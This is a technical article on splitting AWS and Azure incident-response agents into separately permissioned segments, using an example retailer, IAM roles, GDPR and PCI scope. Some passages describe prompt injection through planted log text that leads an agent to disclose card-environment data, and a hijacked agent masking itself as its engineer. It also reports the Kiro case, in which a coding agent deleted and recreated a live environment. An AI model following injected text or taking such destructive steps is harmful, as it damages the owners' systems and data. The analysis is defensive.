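The assumption that the segmented agent never finds an outside cause is probably too harsh, since such causes can leave traces inside its own accounts, like the refused connections in the cart's logs. If the agent found 20% of outside causes this way, the break-even would rise from 14.3% to 20%. Without access to the hub and pipeline, it would then find 57.5% of all causes, still slightly fewer than the global agent.

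A company may also decide to accept fewer correct diagnoses in exchange for less exposure. Without shared access, the agent in Shop's segment misses 15 causes that a global agent would have found, and engineers have to find those themselves. But a mistake by an agent with write access can affect only 12 resources instead of 48. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much an hour of outage costs the retailer and how much it trusts the agent. The retailer should count confident wrong diagnoses separately from cases where the agent stops and reports that the cause seems to lie outside its accounts, because a confident wrong diagnosis does more harm.

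### The cost of running many segments

Every segment needs roles, tool connections, users and settings, and someone has to keep them up to date. AWS describes a platform team of "a few engineers" that manages more than 1,000 Agent Spaces. The team writes a standard template in code. When someone registers a new application, an automated pipeline uses the template to create an Agent Space for the team that owns the application.

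This shows that the central work can stay small even with a very large number of segments. But AWS doesn't name the organisation or count the time that application teams spend on their own Agent Spaces. A mistake in the template, such as an unnecessary permission, would also affect all 1,000 agents.

AWS's *Quotas* sets a default limit of 100 Agent Spaces per account in each region, which AWS will raise on request. Few companies would need that many. AWS re:Post suggests 5 to 15 Agent Spaces for a company with 50 to 100 accounts and 10 to 40 for one with 100 to 400, or roughly one for every ten accounts. Above 400 accounts, it recommends asking AWS for a design.

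Shared accounts add work because each segment needs its own role in every shared account it reads. If three segments all read the network hub, log store and pipeline accounts, those accounts need nine roles in total instead of three. AWS's sample templates give all these roles the same name. Unless the company changes the name, setting up the second segment overwrites the first segment's trust settings, and the first agent loses its access.

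Several segments can clear a backlog faster than one workspace, because each Agent Space by default runs three investigations at once and queues the rest. If nine alarms each need a ten-minute investigation, a single workspace takes 30 minutes to finish them all, while three segments with three alarms each take 10. Separation saves no time if all nine alarms belong to one segment, because that segment cannot use the other two segments' capacity. A customer can also ask AWS to raise the limit, so queues alone are a weak reason to create more segments.

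People and tools also have to know which segment to ask. The skills.sh entry *coordinating-multi-space-devops-agent*, a set of instructions for coding agents, adds a step that sends each question to the right Agent Space. It describes teams with a production space, a staging space and a third space for runbooks (written incident procedures) shared across accounts. It also requires a different authentication method, because an ordinary access token works with only one Agent Space.

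When the cause of an outage lies in another team's accounts, the agent has to hand the investigation over. AWS recommends agreeing on an escalation procedure in advance and giving it to the agent as a runbook. Each handover takes time, and a global workspace would avoid most of them.

### Wide reading, narrow writing

Much of the conflict comes from treating read and write access as one thing. An agent needs to read widely to find a cause, but the repair usually involves one change to one resource. A company can therefore give an agent broad permission to read and very little permission to write. In the checkout example, the agent read the production account, the network hub and the log archive, but the repair was to restore a single connection.

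AWS has built its product this way. Read-only actions are on by default, and since August 2026 customers have been able to turn on actions that create or change resources. The permissions for these actions are in a separate AWS policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, which customers attach to a second, more powerful role.

Even then, the agent never gets the role's full permissions. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a walkthrough by the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, quotes AWS's documentation on this. Once a person approves an action, AWS issues credentials that cover only that operation on those resources. If the person approves a change to one firewall rule, the agent cannot use the credentials to delete a database. The agent also cannot get credentials for any operation outside AWS's list of supported ones.

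For the retailer, Shop's agent could read 17 important resources and change none of them without approval. One approved change to a production resource would put 100 units at risk, compared with 3,114 for a global agent that can write everywhere. Wide read access also helps the person who approves the change, because the agent can show evidence from the network hub rather than just a suspicion.

The design does less to prevent disclosure, and the safety of read-only access depends on what the shared accounts contain. The central log store, for instance, also holds logs from Payments. Wide read access should therefore cover the accounts where a segment's incidents often begin and the records needed to confirm a cause, but it need not cover the whole organisation.

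The separation also fails if a company connects a tool that can write on the agent's behalf. AWS re:Post explains that AWS caps what the agent's own role can do, and suggests a custom tool server for work beyond that cap. The server runs under its own role, which the cap doesn't cover. Because of the risk of prompt injection, AWS advises customers to give the agent only read operations through such servers.

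## Choosing where the boundaries run

A company that wants several segments has to decide which accounts belong together. Divisions by environment, business unit and regulation don't always coincide, so the company also has to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

### Production first

According to AWS re:Post, the team behind AWS's agent has confirmed only one structural rule for every customer, which is to keep production and pre-production in separate Agent Spaces. The retailer's exposure figures help explain why. Suppose the retailer could draw only one boundary and left its shared services out of both halves. An agent working on test systems would have an exposure of 14 units if the boundary separated environments, but 1,208 units in Shop or 1,606 in Payments if it separated business units, because the agent would then hold production credentials.

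For an agent that works on production, however, exposure would be lower after a cut by business unit (1,208 or 1,606 units) than after a cut by environment (2,800 units). Cutting by environment first therefore suits a company whose agents work mainly on test systems, as most agents will early in a rollout.

Environments also run under different rules. In an access model for AI, data and hosting services, Microsoft leaves development open for experiments, controls non-production, and allows no manual writes to production. Changes reach production through the deployment pipeline, and a person who needs an exception gets temporary access. A segment that covers all three environments would have to apply production's rules to developers' experiments or relax them for live systems.

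Hostile text is another reason to use separate agents for test and production. AWS warns that people with authorised access to a company's accounts or connected tools are more likely than others to attack the agent, and may be able to change the logs and resource tags it reads. More people can usually write to test systems than to live ones. If one agent covers both, text someone plants in a test log reaches a model that can also read production.

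### The on-call rule

AWS recommends grouping the accounts within an environment by on-call duty. Each team that responds to alarms gets one Agent Space containing the accounts it would examine during an incident. AWS's example is an e-commerce platform with five accounts. The production on-call team gets an Agent Space with the three that hold the website's front end, the application programming interface and the databases. The non-production team gets another with the staging and development accounts.

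This rule is useful because engineers already know these boundaries and can tell when an account is missing. Under it, AWS recommends two Agent Spaces for a team that owns two independent applications. One is enough for several small services that depend on one another and send their alarms to the same team, or for a single large application spread over several accounts.

The boundary has to cover tools as well as accounts. In AWS's example, the production Agent Space connects only to production code repositories and the non-production one only to development repositories. If a company keeps all its code in one repository, both agents will read the same code.

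In a small company, the same engineers often look after both production and testing, so on-call duties don't separate the two. AWS suggests that such a team might manage with one Agent Space per application, but that would put live and test systems in the same segment, against AWS's advice elsewhere in the same article. Production should still be kept separate, because one team can use two Agent Spaces. The team has to switch between them, but a mistake in testing then doesn't affect production.

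AWS's samples don't always match its advice either. Some code in the same article connects accounts named Prod, Dev and Test to a single Agent Space. In the AWS re:Post article, Lokesh Gupta lists separating production as a key principle, but several diagrams put a business unit's staging account beside its production account. One diagram puts production, development and staging together, and a quick-reference table recommends adding both an application's production and staging accounts.

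Gupta gives no reason for the mixture, but a plausible one is that an engineer who sees a release work in staging and fail in production will want to compare the two. But a company that copies these samples into its standard template will get mixed segments everywhere. On 2 December 2026, AWS published guidance on linking production and non-production Agent Spaces, so teams that need such comparisons may not have to merge the spaces.

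It is safer to start with a narrow Agent Space. AWS calls the choice of scope a "two-way door", meaning that a company can change the settings later to widen or narrow the space. But if the company removes an account, the agent may already have copied information from it into investigation records and memories.

### Three patterns for business units

Gupta describes three ways to divide the agent among business units. They depend mostly on who runs the network and the central logs.

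| | Centralised | Federated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs networks and logs | Central team | Each unit | Central team |
| Who runs deployment pipelines | Central team | Each unit | Each unit |
| What a unit's agent can read outside the unit | Shared infrastructure | Nothing | Shared infrastructure |
| One Agent Space for each | Service, across units | Unit | Service within a unit |
| Agent Spaces that include the central logs | All | Organisation-level only | All |

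Gupta considers the hybrid pattern the most common. A unit looks after its own applications and pipeline but depends on the central network.

The federated pattern gives the strongest separation. Each unit has its own network and logs, and its agent has no access to any other unit. An additional Agent Space covers the little that is organisation-wide. The pattern suits units that must keep their data apart, but it works only if they are independent. In another AWS re:Post article, each line of business has its own reliability team, which owns an Agent Space and decides who may use it.

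In the other two patterns, the separation is weaker than the table suggests. "Shared infrastructure" includes the central logs, which record activity in every unit. Gupta also gives the central team an Agent Space that can read the network, the logs, the security tools and every unit's production accounts, to trace network faults end to end. At the retailer, this Agent Space could read 34 of the 48 important resources, giving it most of the reach of a global workspace.

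AWS's guidance for central teams recommends narrower access, with an Agent Space that includes only the accounts that hold shared databases, networks, logs and monitoring, and a role that can read only the resources the team supports. This narrower access is the better default. If the central team often needs to check the far end of a connection, its role in the production accounts can allow reading network settings but not application logs or data.

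The number of accounts is a poor guide to how many segments to create. Gupta's ranges average roughly one segment for every ten accounts, but they are wide and overlap, so a company with 100 accounts could have anywhere from 5 to 40 segments and still follow the advice. Gupta also suggests considering separate segments by region for 100 to 400 accounts, and a tiered design above 400. It makes more sense to base the segments on teams, environments and legal requirements, and let those determine the number.

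Automatically installing an agent's role across accounts can undo the boundary between environments. AWS lets a company group its accounts into folders, called organizational units, and install the role in every account in a folder, including accounts it adds later. Gupta recommends this because new accounts need no manual work. But in Gupta's example, each business unit has one folder for its production, staging and development accounts, so all of them get a role that trusts the same Agent Space. To preserve the environment boundary, the company would need separate production and non-production folders within each business unit.

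### Handing over an investigation

An agent sometimes finds that a fault probably originates in another segment. For these cases, AWS recommends agreeing on an escalation runbook and tagging each shared resource with the applications that use it. An agent that finds a fault in a shared database can then identify which other teams the fault affects.

Under Gupta's sample instructions for faults in shared accounts, the agent records the cause, notes who changed what and when, marks the problem as one in shared infrastructure, and recommends telling the central team. It then checks whether the same change has affected other business units.

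These instructions apply when the agent can read the account where the fault began. If the cause lies in another business unit, the agent can't read that account, so its handover has to be based on what it can establish from its own side. Suppose customers can't pay on the retailer's website. Shop's agent might report that Payments began refusing requests at 14:05, that Shop had released nothing that day, and that the network path was healthy. Payments' agent would then know when the fault began and could start by checking its own releases around that time.

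AWS's links between Agent Spaces make handovers more automatic. AWS has offered them since 2 December 2026 under the name constellations. A link joins a lead to its members or a consumer to the service it depends on, and an administrator has to set up both ends. If a member's findings point beyond its own accounts, it escalates to the lead, which can bring in other members. AWS records every action between teams in its audit log.

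The links don't give one Agent Space access to another's accounts, but they do let information pass between Agent Spaces. AWS advertises that the agent shares findings in real time, and a finding may include some of the data it is based on. Links between ordinary production segments are probably worth this risk. If one side holds regulated data, the company should check what the findings contain before creating the link.

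It isn't yet clear how much time constellations save. AWS quotes Prem Kumar Dhayalan, an engineer at Capital One, who says that a customer's login touches hundreds of components run by many teams and that constellations help the bank find causes faster, but AWS gives no figures.

The retailer could avoid handovers by letting Shop's agent read Payments. In the earlier example, 20 of Shop's 200 incidents began in Payments, so if each handover takes 15 minutes (an invented figure), handovers add five hours in total. Removing them would mean giving the agent standing access to Payments' 16 production resources, including those that handle card data. Five hours of failed payments could be very expensive for a large retailer, but it could reduce the delay with a link and a good runbook before considering wider access.

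### Where the data goes

Regulation may require a boundary even within one environment and team. For example, one team could look after both of Payments' production accounts, but the EU account holds data subject to European law. The retailer has to establish separately where AWS stores what the agent finds, where the model processes it, who can read it, and which systems an auditor will examine, because a good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

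AWS divides its data centres into regions, each in one part of the world. According to AWS's *Supported Regions*, an Agent Space's investigations, recommendations and map of resources stay in the region where the customer creates the space. But the agent can read resources in every region of each account it connects to. If the retailer created an Agent Space in Virginia and connected its EU account, the agent would read logs in Frankfurt and store its findings in Virginia. Those findings could include extracts from the customer database, though the database itself would not move.

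AWS sends each inference request to whichever region has suitable capacity, so the model may run in a different region from the Agent Space. The limits on which regions AWS can use depend on where the Agent Space is.

| Location of the Agent Space | Where AWS may run the model |
|---|---|
| European Union | European Union |
| United States | United States |
| Australia | Australia |
| Japan | Japan |
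| Singapore, Mumbai, São Paulo | Worldwide |
| Seoul | Across regions, with no limit to one geography |
| Anywhere not listed | United States, by default |

Most of these rules come from AWS's June 2026 security documentation, and AWS added Seoul in October. The June list omits the United Kingdom and Canada, where AWS also offers the agent, so Agent Spaces there would fall under the US default. AWS revised its description of inference in European regions in September, so a British customer should check the current wording.

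AWS encrypts the data in transit, does not train models on it, and describes the processing outside the home region as stateless. These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't satisfy a rule that data must remain in one country, because the prompt still leaves the country and may contain log entries with customers' names. AWS's agent doesn't filter personal data from its summaries or chat answers, and AWS makes its own customers responsible for removing such data before it reaches the logs.

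Anyone with access to an Agent Space may also see more than their own work. In August 2026, Classmethod signed in to one Agent Space as two different users and found that chats were private, but custom agents, instructions, skills and memories were shared. If the agent stores a detail from the EU account as a memory, all users of that Agent Space can read it, including those outside the EU. In November, AWS added access profiles, which give groups of users different permissions within one Agent Space. A separate Agent Space is still easier to explain to an auditor, because its user list shows who can read its contents.

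### What the GDPR requires

Article 44 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to transfer personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if they meet certain conditions. These conditions also apply when the recipient passes the data on. Under Article 45, the European Commission can decide that a country protects personal data adequately. Without such a decision, a company can usually rely on safeguards listed in Article 46, such as standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved.

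The GDPR applies as soon as an agent reads a customer's record, even if the agent has read-only access, because Article 4 counts retrieving and consulting personal data as processing.

If the retailer creates the EU segment in Frankfurt, AWS stores the findings there and runs the model within the EU, so this part of the design sends no data outside the EU. If it connects the EU account to an Agent Space in Virginia, extracts go to the United States and the retailer needs a legal basis for sending them. It may well have one, but it would have to document this for an agent that chooses which logs to read.

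Even if the retailer chooses Frankfurt, the agent could post a finding to a chat service that stores messages elsewhere, because AWS doesn't tie connections to outside tools to a region. The retailer may also let a sister company in another country use the Agent Space. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats remote access by a separate company outside the European Economic Area as a transfer.

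Removing personal data from the logs helps with all of this. It also fits Article 5, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires. An agent can usually diagnose a failed payment from a transaction number and an error code, without the customer's name.

### Restricting regions, and exempting the agent

Many companies restrict the regions their accounts can use with a service control policy, a rule that an organisation applies to its accounts and that roles inside those accounts cannot override. A typical policy blocks any request to a region outside an approved list.

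AWS states that such a policy, which restricts customer content to particular regions, doesn't affect where its agent runs its model. A company could block every region except Frankfurt and still have AWS process its prompts elsewhere in the EU. Companies that build on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, also have to make inference across regions fit their own policies. In *Implementing Cross-Region Inference with Amazon Bedrock while Maintaining Your Landing Zone Structure*, Nocaj and Rollwagen describe this as a particular challenge for companies with rules on where their data must stay.

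The policy does control which resources the agent can read, but Gupta gives conflicting advice on how to use it. Blocking a region prevents the agent from investigating anything there, so Gupta first recommends exempting every role whose name begins with "DevOpsAgentRole-". The policy then refuses a request only if the region is not on the allowed list and the caller's role name lacks that prefix. Later in the article, Gupta recommends blocking regions without the exemption to limit what the agent can investigate.

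The exemption helps a company that has resources outside its approved regions, perhaps from before the policy. If the policy has worked from the start, there should be little in those regions to investigate. But anyone who can create a role with a matching name can get around the policy. If the more powerful role for approved changes has a name that starts the same way, the exemption covers changes as well as reading.

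A company that needs the agent to look in another region can instead add that region to the agent's approved list, a fix Gupta also mentions. If it must make an exemption, it should name the exact read-only role and the account it belongs to. The restriction matters most for a segment built around European data, because without it the agent reads every region of each connected account.

### Card payments and the scope of an audit

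The requirements of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) depend on which systems could affect card data. Companies that take card payments have to identify their cardholder data environment, the systems that store, process or transmit card details. Segmentation can keep other systems out of the audit. Without it, the whole network is in scope and every requirement applies, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the scope of a PCI DSS assessment for a network* (2012).

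According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "adequate network segmentation" in the PCI DSS?*, to exclude a system from scope, a company must isolate it well enough that an attacker who compromised it could not affect the security of the card environment. Like Jarmak's definition of blast radius, this test depends on what a system could do rather than what it normally does.

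The council's test concerns networks, but an agent can connect systems that have no network route between them. For example, a test server in Shop's development account might have no route to Payments, while a global agent reads the server's logs and also has a role in Payments production. An attacker who takes over the server can write instructions into its logs, and the agent might follow them and disclose what it can read in Payments. When a company uses segmentation to reduce its scope, the PCI Security Standards Council requires the assessor to verify that the segmentation works and to determine whether connected systems give other systems a path to card data. An assessor could reasonably treat this agent as such a path and bring Shop's test server into scope.

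The agent itself would be hard to exclude from PCI scope. *Appropriate PCI Management Scoping Under Version 4.0.1*, from the audit firm Crowe, lists three conditions for a system to be out of scope, including having no connection to the card environment. On that reading, any agent with a role in Payments production is in scope, even if it can only read. A separate Payments agent will therefore still be in scope, but using one can help keep the retailer's other agents, and the systems they read, out of scope.

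Shared services complicate the separation between Shop and Payments. Shop's agent benefits from reading the network hub and the deployment pipeline, but the pipeline installs software in Payments production, so it can affect card data. If the agent has read-only access to both, an attacker who controls it can't change Payments' software but could learn how the network protects it. The retailer can limit the agent's role to the routes and releases that concern Shop, and should ask its assessor whether this is enough before relying on the separation.

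According to Compass IT Compliance's *How to Define Your Cardholder Data Environment (CDE) Under PCI DSS*, merchants must test the separation every year and after any significant change to the network, and service providers every six months. Assessors try to reach card systems from networks that are supposedly out of scope, and if they succeed, the systems they connected from come back into scope. A company can test an agent the same way by asking it, from Shop's segment, to read something in Payments and checking that Payments blocks the attempt. A cautious retailer would repeat this test whenever it adds an account or tool to a segment, so widening the scope takes more care than AWS's "two-way door" suggests.

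Systems outside the audit still need protection. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance PCI DSS Scoping and Segmentation* notes that attackers in data breaches commonly start with a system the company considered out of scope and work their way towards the card data.

### The retailer's six segments

The retailer divides its ten accounts among six Agent Spaces. An agent can propose changes only in the accounts where it works. The production agents can also read the parts of the network and pipeline accounts that concern them. The last column counts every important resource in an account the agent can read, so it is an upper limit.

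| Segment | Accounts where the agent works | Other accounts it reads | Important resources |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Shop non-production | Shop development and staging | None | 8 |
| Payments non-production | Payments development and staging | None | 6 |
| Shop production | Shop production | Network, pipeline | 17 |
| Payments production | Payments production | Network, pipeline | 15 |
| Payments EU | Payments EU production | Network, pipeline | 11 |
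| Platform | Network, central logs, pipeline | None | 6 |

In both business units, the first boundary separates production from non-production. This lets the retailer try out an agent on test systems, where the weighted exposure is 8 or 6 units instead of more than 1,000.

The retailer separates Shop production from Payments production because different teams respond to their alarms and because it wants to keep Shop out of the card audit. The drawback is that about one in ten of Shop's incidents requires a handover. The retailer links the two Agent Spaces but keeps card and customer details out of the logs, so that findings can be shared safely between them.

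The boundary between the two business units' test systems is the hardest to justify, because a combined segment would have an exposure of only 14 units. The retailer separates them because each business unit's developers look after their own test accounts, and because Payments' staging account contains unreleased payment software. A company with one team for all its test systems could reasonably keep them together.

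The EU segment exists only for legal reasons. The retailer creates it in Frankfurt, gives access only to staff in the EU, and restricts the agent's role to European regions, with no exemptions. It doesn't link this Agent Space to the others at first. When an incident crosses the boundary, an engineer passes on times and error codes but no customer data. Shop's logs may also contain details of EU customers, which would raise the same legal questions. Removing those details would be simpler than creating a second Shop segment.

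The platform team gets the narrow design, with no access to the business units' production accounts. Its agent can therefore read 6 important resources, compared with 34 under Gupta's broader pattern. When a network fault requires evidence from a production account, the team requests it through that account's segment.

Six segments for ten accounts is far more than Gupta's ranges imply. The retailer is small, but it takes card payments, serves EU customers and has two business units, so it has many of the same reasons to divide its systems as a much larger company. A global workspace would need 10 roles, one per account. This design needs 16, because each of the three production segments also needs its own role in both the network account and the pipeline account.

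In return, the resources in the largest segment, Shop production, make up only 39% of the global workspace's exposure. The platform segment's own resources make up about 10%, but it can reach far more through the pipeline.

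## Giving each segment its own identity and credentials

The retailer's six segments have no effect until its accounts enforce them. AWS checks the identity and permissions behind every request, so the first step is to give each segment an identity that no person or other segment uses.

### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

The quickest way to give a coding agent access is to run it with the permissions of the engineer who uses it. According to the Financial Times, AWS did this with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, before an outage in mid-December 2025.

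The newspaper's February 2026 article relied on four people familiar with the outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. Engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although AWS normally required it.

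Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

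The newspaper reported a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company.

The Financial Times and Amazon accounts of the December outage differ mainly about blame. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and Amazon says those permissions were too broad. If both are right, an agent that inherits a person's permissions also inherits any mistake in them, even when the agent itself is configured correctly. The engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand, as Amazon says, but an agent looking for a fix may immediately use an unnecessary permission that a person might hold for years without using.

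Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. Peer review can stop a bad plan if the reviewer notices the problem. The safeguards Amazon named don't include a separate identity for Kiro, which would limit the damage even if a reviewer misses the problem.

In December 2026, AWS announced identities for agents. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". That rule would not have prevented the Kiro outage, because Kiro had the same access as the engineer. An agent usually needs much less access than the person, since it works on one task in one segment. KBY Technologies also points out that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever its identity is called.

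Agents on engineers' laptops are especially hard to separate from the people who use them. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart in AWS's audit log. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex set an environment variable with a session number when they launch a tool. The company's sign-in service can add this information to the token it issues, and AWS then records whether a person or an agent made each request.

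This helps engineers trace a mistake, but it relies on the agent identifying itself. A hijacked agent could clear the variable and pass as the engineer, so giving broad access to every process that doesn't identify itself as an agent would be unsafe. A company could instead give all processes on the laptop the narrow role and require the engineer to confirm on a separate device before using a broader one.

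### A role that trusts one segment

An AWS role has a trust policy, which lists who may take on the role, and a permissions policy, which lists what they may then do. AWS re:Post provides a template for the role that AWS's agent uses in each account. For the retailer's Shop production segment, the trust policy would amount to this:

```
Who may enter:  aidevops.amazonaws.com
How:            sts:AssumeRole
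Only if:        aws:SourceArn     = Shop production's Agent Space
                aws:SourceAccount = the account that hosts it
```

The first line names the AWS service that runs the agent, and the second is the request to take on a role. The service is the same for every AWS customer, so a role that trusted it without conditions could be open to other companies' Agent Spaces. The last two lines restrict the role to one Agent Space in one account.

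The conditions are worth checking because some set-ups are looser. When a customer activates the agent through AWS Support, AWS creates a role whose conditions cover the Agent Spaces in the customer's account. These conditions keep out other customers, but they may not separate segments that the customer hosts in the same account.

AWS re:Post recommends hosting Agent Spaces in a separate account that runs no applications. This makes sense because each Agent Space also gets a role in its host account. However, Agent Spaces in the same account share its credentials for outside tools. According to AWS's June 2026 security documentation, each Agent Space selects its own repositories or channels, but the underlying token covers them all. A company can avoid sharing a token between production and testing by hosting the Agent Spaces for each in separate accounts and registering the tools separately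 in each account.

Users get access to the agent through another role, which belongs to the web application. If they sign in through AWS's identity service, AWS passes on their identity "for auditing only", according to AWS re:Post. The log records who asked a question, but that person's permissions don't limit what the agent reads to answer it, so the confused deputy problem remains. Unless the company sets up narrower access profiles, it should admit only people who may see everything in the segment.

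### The role's policy and AWS's ceiling

Once the agent has taken on a role, AWS applies a second limit, called a session policy. A request succeeds only if both policies allow it:

```
effective permissions = role's policy ∩ AWS's ceiling
```

Suppose Shop's agent is investigating a failed checkout and asks to list the route tables in the network account. The request succeeds because the role there trusts Shop production's Agent Space, the role's policy allows the request, and the ceiling allows reading configuration.

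The agent then requests a customer's order from DynamoDB, an AWS database service. An administrator has already given the role in Shop's production account permission to do this because it seemed useful. AWS still refuses the request because the ceiling blocks reading individual records. The ceiling blocks this operation, `GetItem`, but allows many others that begin with "Get", so the prefix doesn't show whether an operation is allowed.

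| Request | Role trusts the segment | Role's policy allows it | Ceiling allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's agent lists route tables | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Shop's agent reads an order | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Payments' agent requests Shop's role | No | Not checked | Not checked | Refused |

The permissions ceiling protects databases better than it protects logs. The AWS re:Post sample role for a log account lets the agent read events from every log group, and those events may contain the same customer details that the agent can't read in the database.

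AWS can also raise the limit on what the agent can do. In June 2026, it allowed the agent to run queries in Athena, a service that searches stored files, so that the agent could use security logs. If a customer's role had already permitted such queries, the agent would have gained access without any action by the customer. The standard policy that customers attach to the role also changes. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) notes that versions 8 and 9 added read access to cost reports, among other things.

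Classmethod also notes that customers can add permissions beyond the standard policy from a list that AWS publishes. Although AWS re:Post describes the standard policy as the ceiling, the actual ceiling is probably that policy plus the listed permissions. A company that wants a stable limit should write its own policy for the role and treat AWS's ceiling as a backup.

Such a policy names the operations that the segment's investigations need and, where possible, the exact resources. AWS warns that the agent can access things its map of an application doesn't show, and that only policies can truly limit its access.

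Many of AWS's "Describe" operations return every resource of one type in an account, and a policy can't restrict them to a single item. The retailer plans to show Shop's agent only the routes that concern Shop, but permission to list route tables would also reveal Payments' routes. The retailer may have to give the agent a filtered copy of the network configuration instead, or tell its card assessor that the agent can read all of it.

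### Credentials for an approved change

AWS's standard policy for the agent's separate change role allows every operation on every resource except those in nine services, most of which manage accounts, identities and credentials. AWS created the policy in June 2026 and edited it in August, shortly before releasing the feature.

Those exceptions matter because an agent that could issue credentials could use them to leave its segment. But a policy that allows everything except the listed exceptions also allows any service AWS adds later. The retailer would do better to list the actions it wants to allow, such as adding routes to Shop's own route tables.

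AWS narrows this role for each change, which Takayama (2026) tested on two faults in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. In the first test, Takayama cut an application off from its database by removing a firewall rule. The agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule. The broad role allowed this, but AWS blocked it because the operation wasn't on its list of supported changes. In the second test, an application had lost its internet connection and the agent proposed adding a route. AWS supported that operation, so once Takayama approved it, the agent added the route and the application recovered.

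Some operations remain off limits even if the role allows them and a person approves them. The agent won't delete resources, change the boundaries that limit a role's permissions, or pass a role to another service. Passing a role could let the agent start a server with more access than its own. Anyone who wants to delete something must do it with their own credentials.

With these rules, the agent could not have deleted an environment as Kiro reportedly did, at least through its own change operations. The rules also make the agent less useful in an emergency. Takayama's firewall fault was simple and the agent had diagnosed it correctly, but a person still had to repair it.

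### When two segments use the same role name

AWS's sample code names every segment's role `DevOpsAgentRole-SecondaryAccount`, so a second deployment in a shared account overwrites the first one's trust policy.

At the retailer, Shop's team might deploy the role in the network account first, with a trust policy that names Shop's Agent Space. A week later, Payments' team deploys the same template with its own Agent Space. The account still has one role with that name, but the role now trusts only Payments' Agent Space. Shop's agent can no longer read the network, and Shop's team may not notice until they need the agent during an outage.

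When an account's connection shows as "Invalid", AWS re:Post lists a mismatched trust policy as the cause and advises removing and re-adding the account. If Shop's team follows this advice and also redeploys the template, it will lock out Payments.

The retailer's design has 16 roles in its ten accounts. Four segments need access to both the network account and the pipeline account. With the fixed name, only the last role in each of those two accounts would remain, leaving 10 roles in total. Three of the four agents would lose access to the network account, and three would lose access to the pipeline account.

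Each role name should include its segment, as in `DevOpsAgentRole-Shop-Production`. AWS itself adds a suffix to the role names when a customer activates the agent through AWS Support. After each new deployment, the platform team should check that the older segments can still read the accounts they share, because a test of the new segment alone would succeed even if the older ones had lost access.

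If Shop and Payments share a role name, a permission that someone adds for Shop may later be available to Payments' agent when it uses the role. Separate names help prevent this, and the account's records then show which segment each role belongs to.

### Azure's permission levels and temporary elevation

Microsoft's equivalent product is Azure SRE Agent. Each agent gets its own managed identity, a software account whose credentials Azure manages, so nobody has to store a password. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that this identity has no permissions until a customer assigns it resource groups, which are folders of related resources within a subscription.

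The customer chooses between two levels of access. Reader lets the agent view resources, logs and metrics. Privileged also lets it change the types of resource it detects in those groups. If a group contains container applications, for example, the agent gets permission to modify container applications.

Even a Reader agent can make some changes. Both levels include the Monitoring Contributor role for the whole subscription, so that the agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings. An agent assigned to one resource group could therefore silence alerts for another. Companies that want separate segments on Azure should put them in separate subscriptions.

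For other changes, Microsoft describes three scopes. To compare them, suppose Shop's production system were on Azure, with its 12 important resources in four groups of three. With the earlier weight of 100 for each production resource, the scopes would give these exposures:

| Scope of write access | Microsoft's recommendation | Exposure in Shop production |
|---|---|---:|
| One resource | Start here | 100 |
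| One resource group | Production | 300 |
| Whole subscription | Development and testing only | 1,200 |

Microsoft suggests subscription-wide access for reading across several groups, so a company can let an agent read widely while limiting where it can write. Customers can't remove individual permissions from the standard levels, but they can create a custom role that allows only specific operations. Adding such a role to Reader gives more control than choosing Privileged.

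Azure's agent also has fixed limits. It refuses to run commands that delete or remove resources, or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. Customers can also place a read-only lock on a resource, which stops the agent from changing it whatever permissions the agent has. The agent shouldn't be able to remove the lock, because that requires a delete command. Locks protect a resource's configuration but not the data inside it, so an agent with a database password could still delete records from a locked database server.

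When the managed identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask to use a person's permissions temporarily. For example, a Reader agent that concludes an application needs more servers can request authorisation to add them. If someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role approves, the agent makes the change with that administrator's permissions, then returns to its own identity. Ordinary users and anyone with a personal Microsoft account can't approve these requests.

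This is safer than the arrangement reported at AWS, because Kiro had the engineer's permissions throughout its work. But the agent still briefly uses a person's permissions, and Microsoft, unlike AWS, describes no step that limits them to the one approved operation. If the administrator manages both Shop and Payments, the elevated agent might be able to change either. A company can reduce this risk by giving each segment its own administrators, whose accounts have no permissions in other segments.

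Microsoft also lists assigning roles among the commands its agent can run. An administrator who approves such a command might permanently widen the agent's access. AWS, by contrast, excludes identity management from its standard policy for changes. Azure customers should approve the agent's commands from accounts that can't assign roles.

### Credentials that expire

When an agent assumes an AWS role, it gets credentials that expire automatically. This limits how long a thief can use them and makes forgotten copies much less dangerous.

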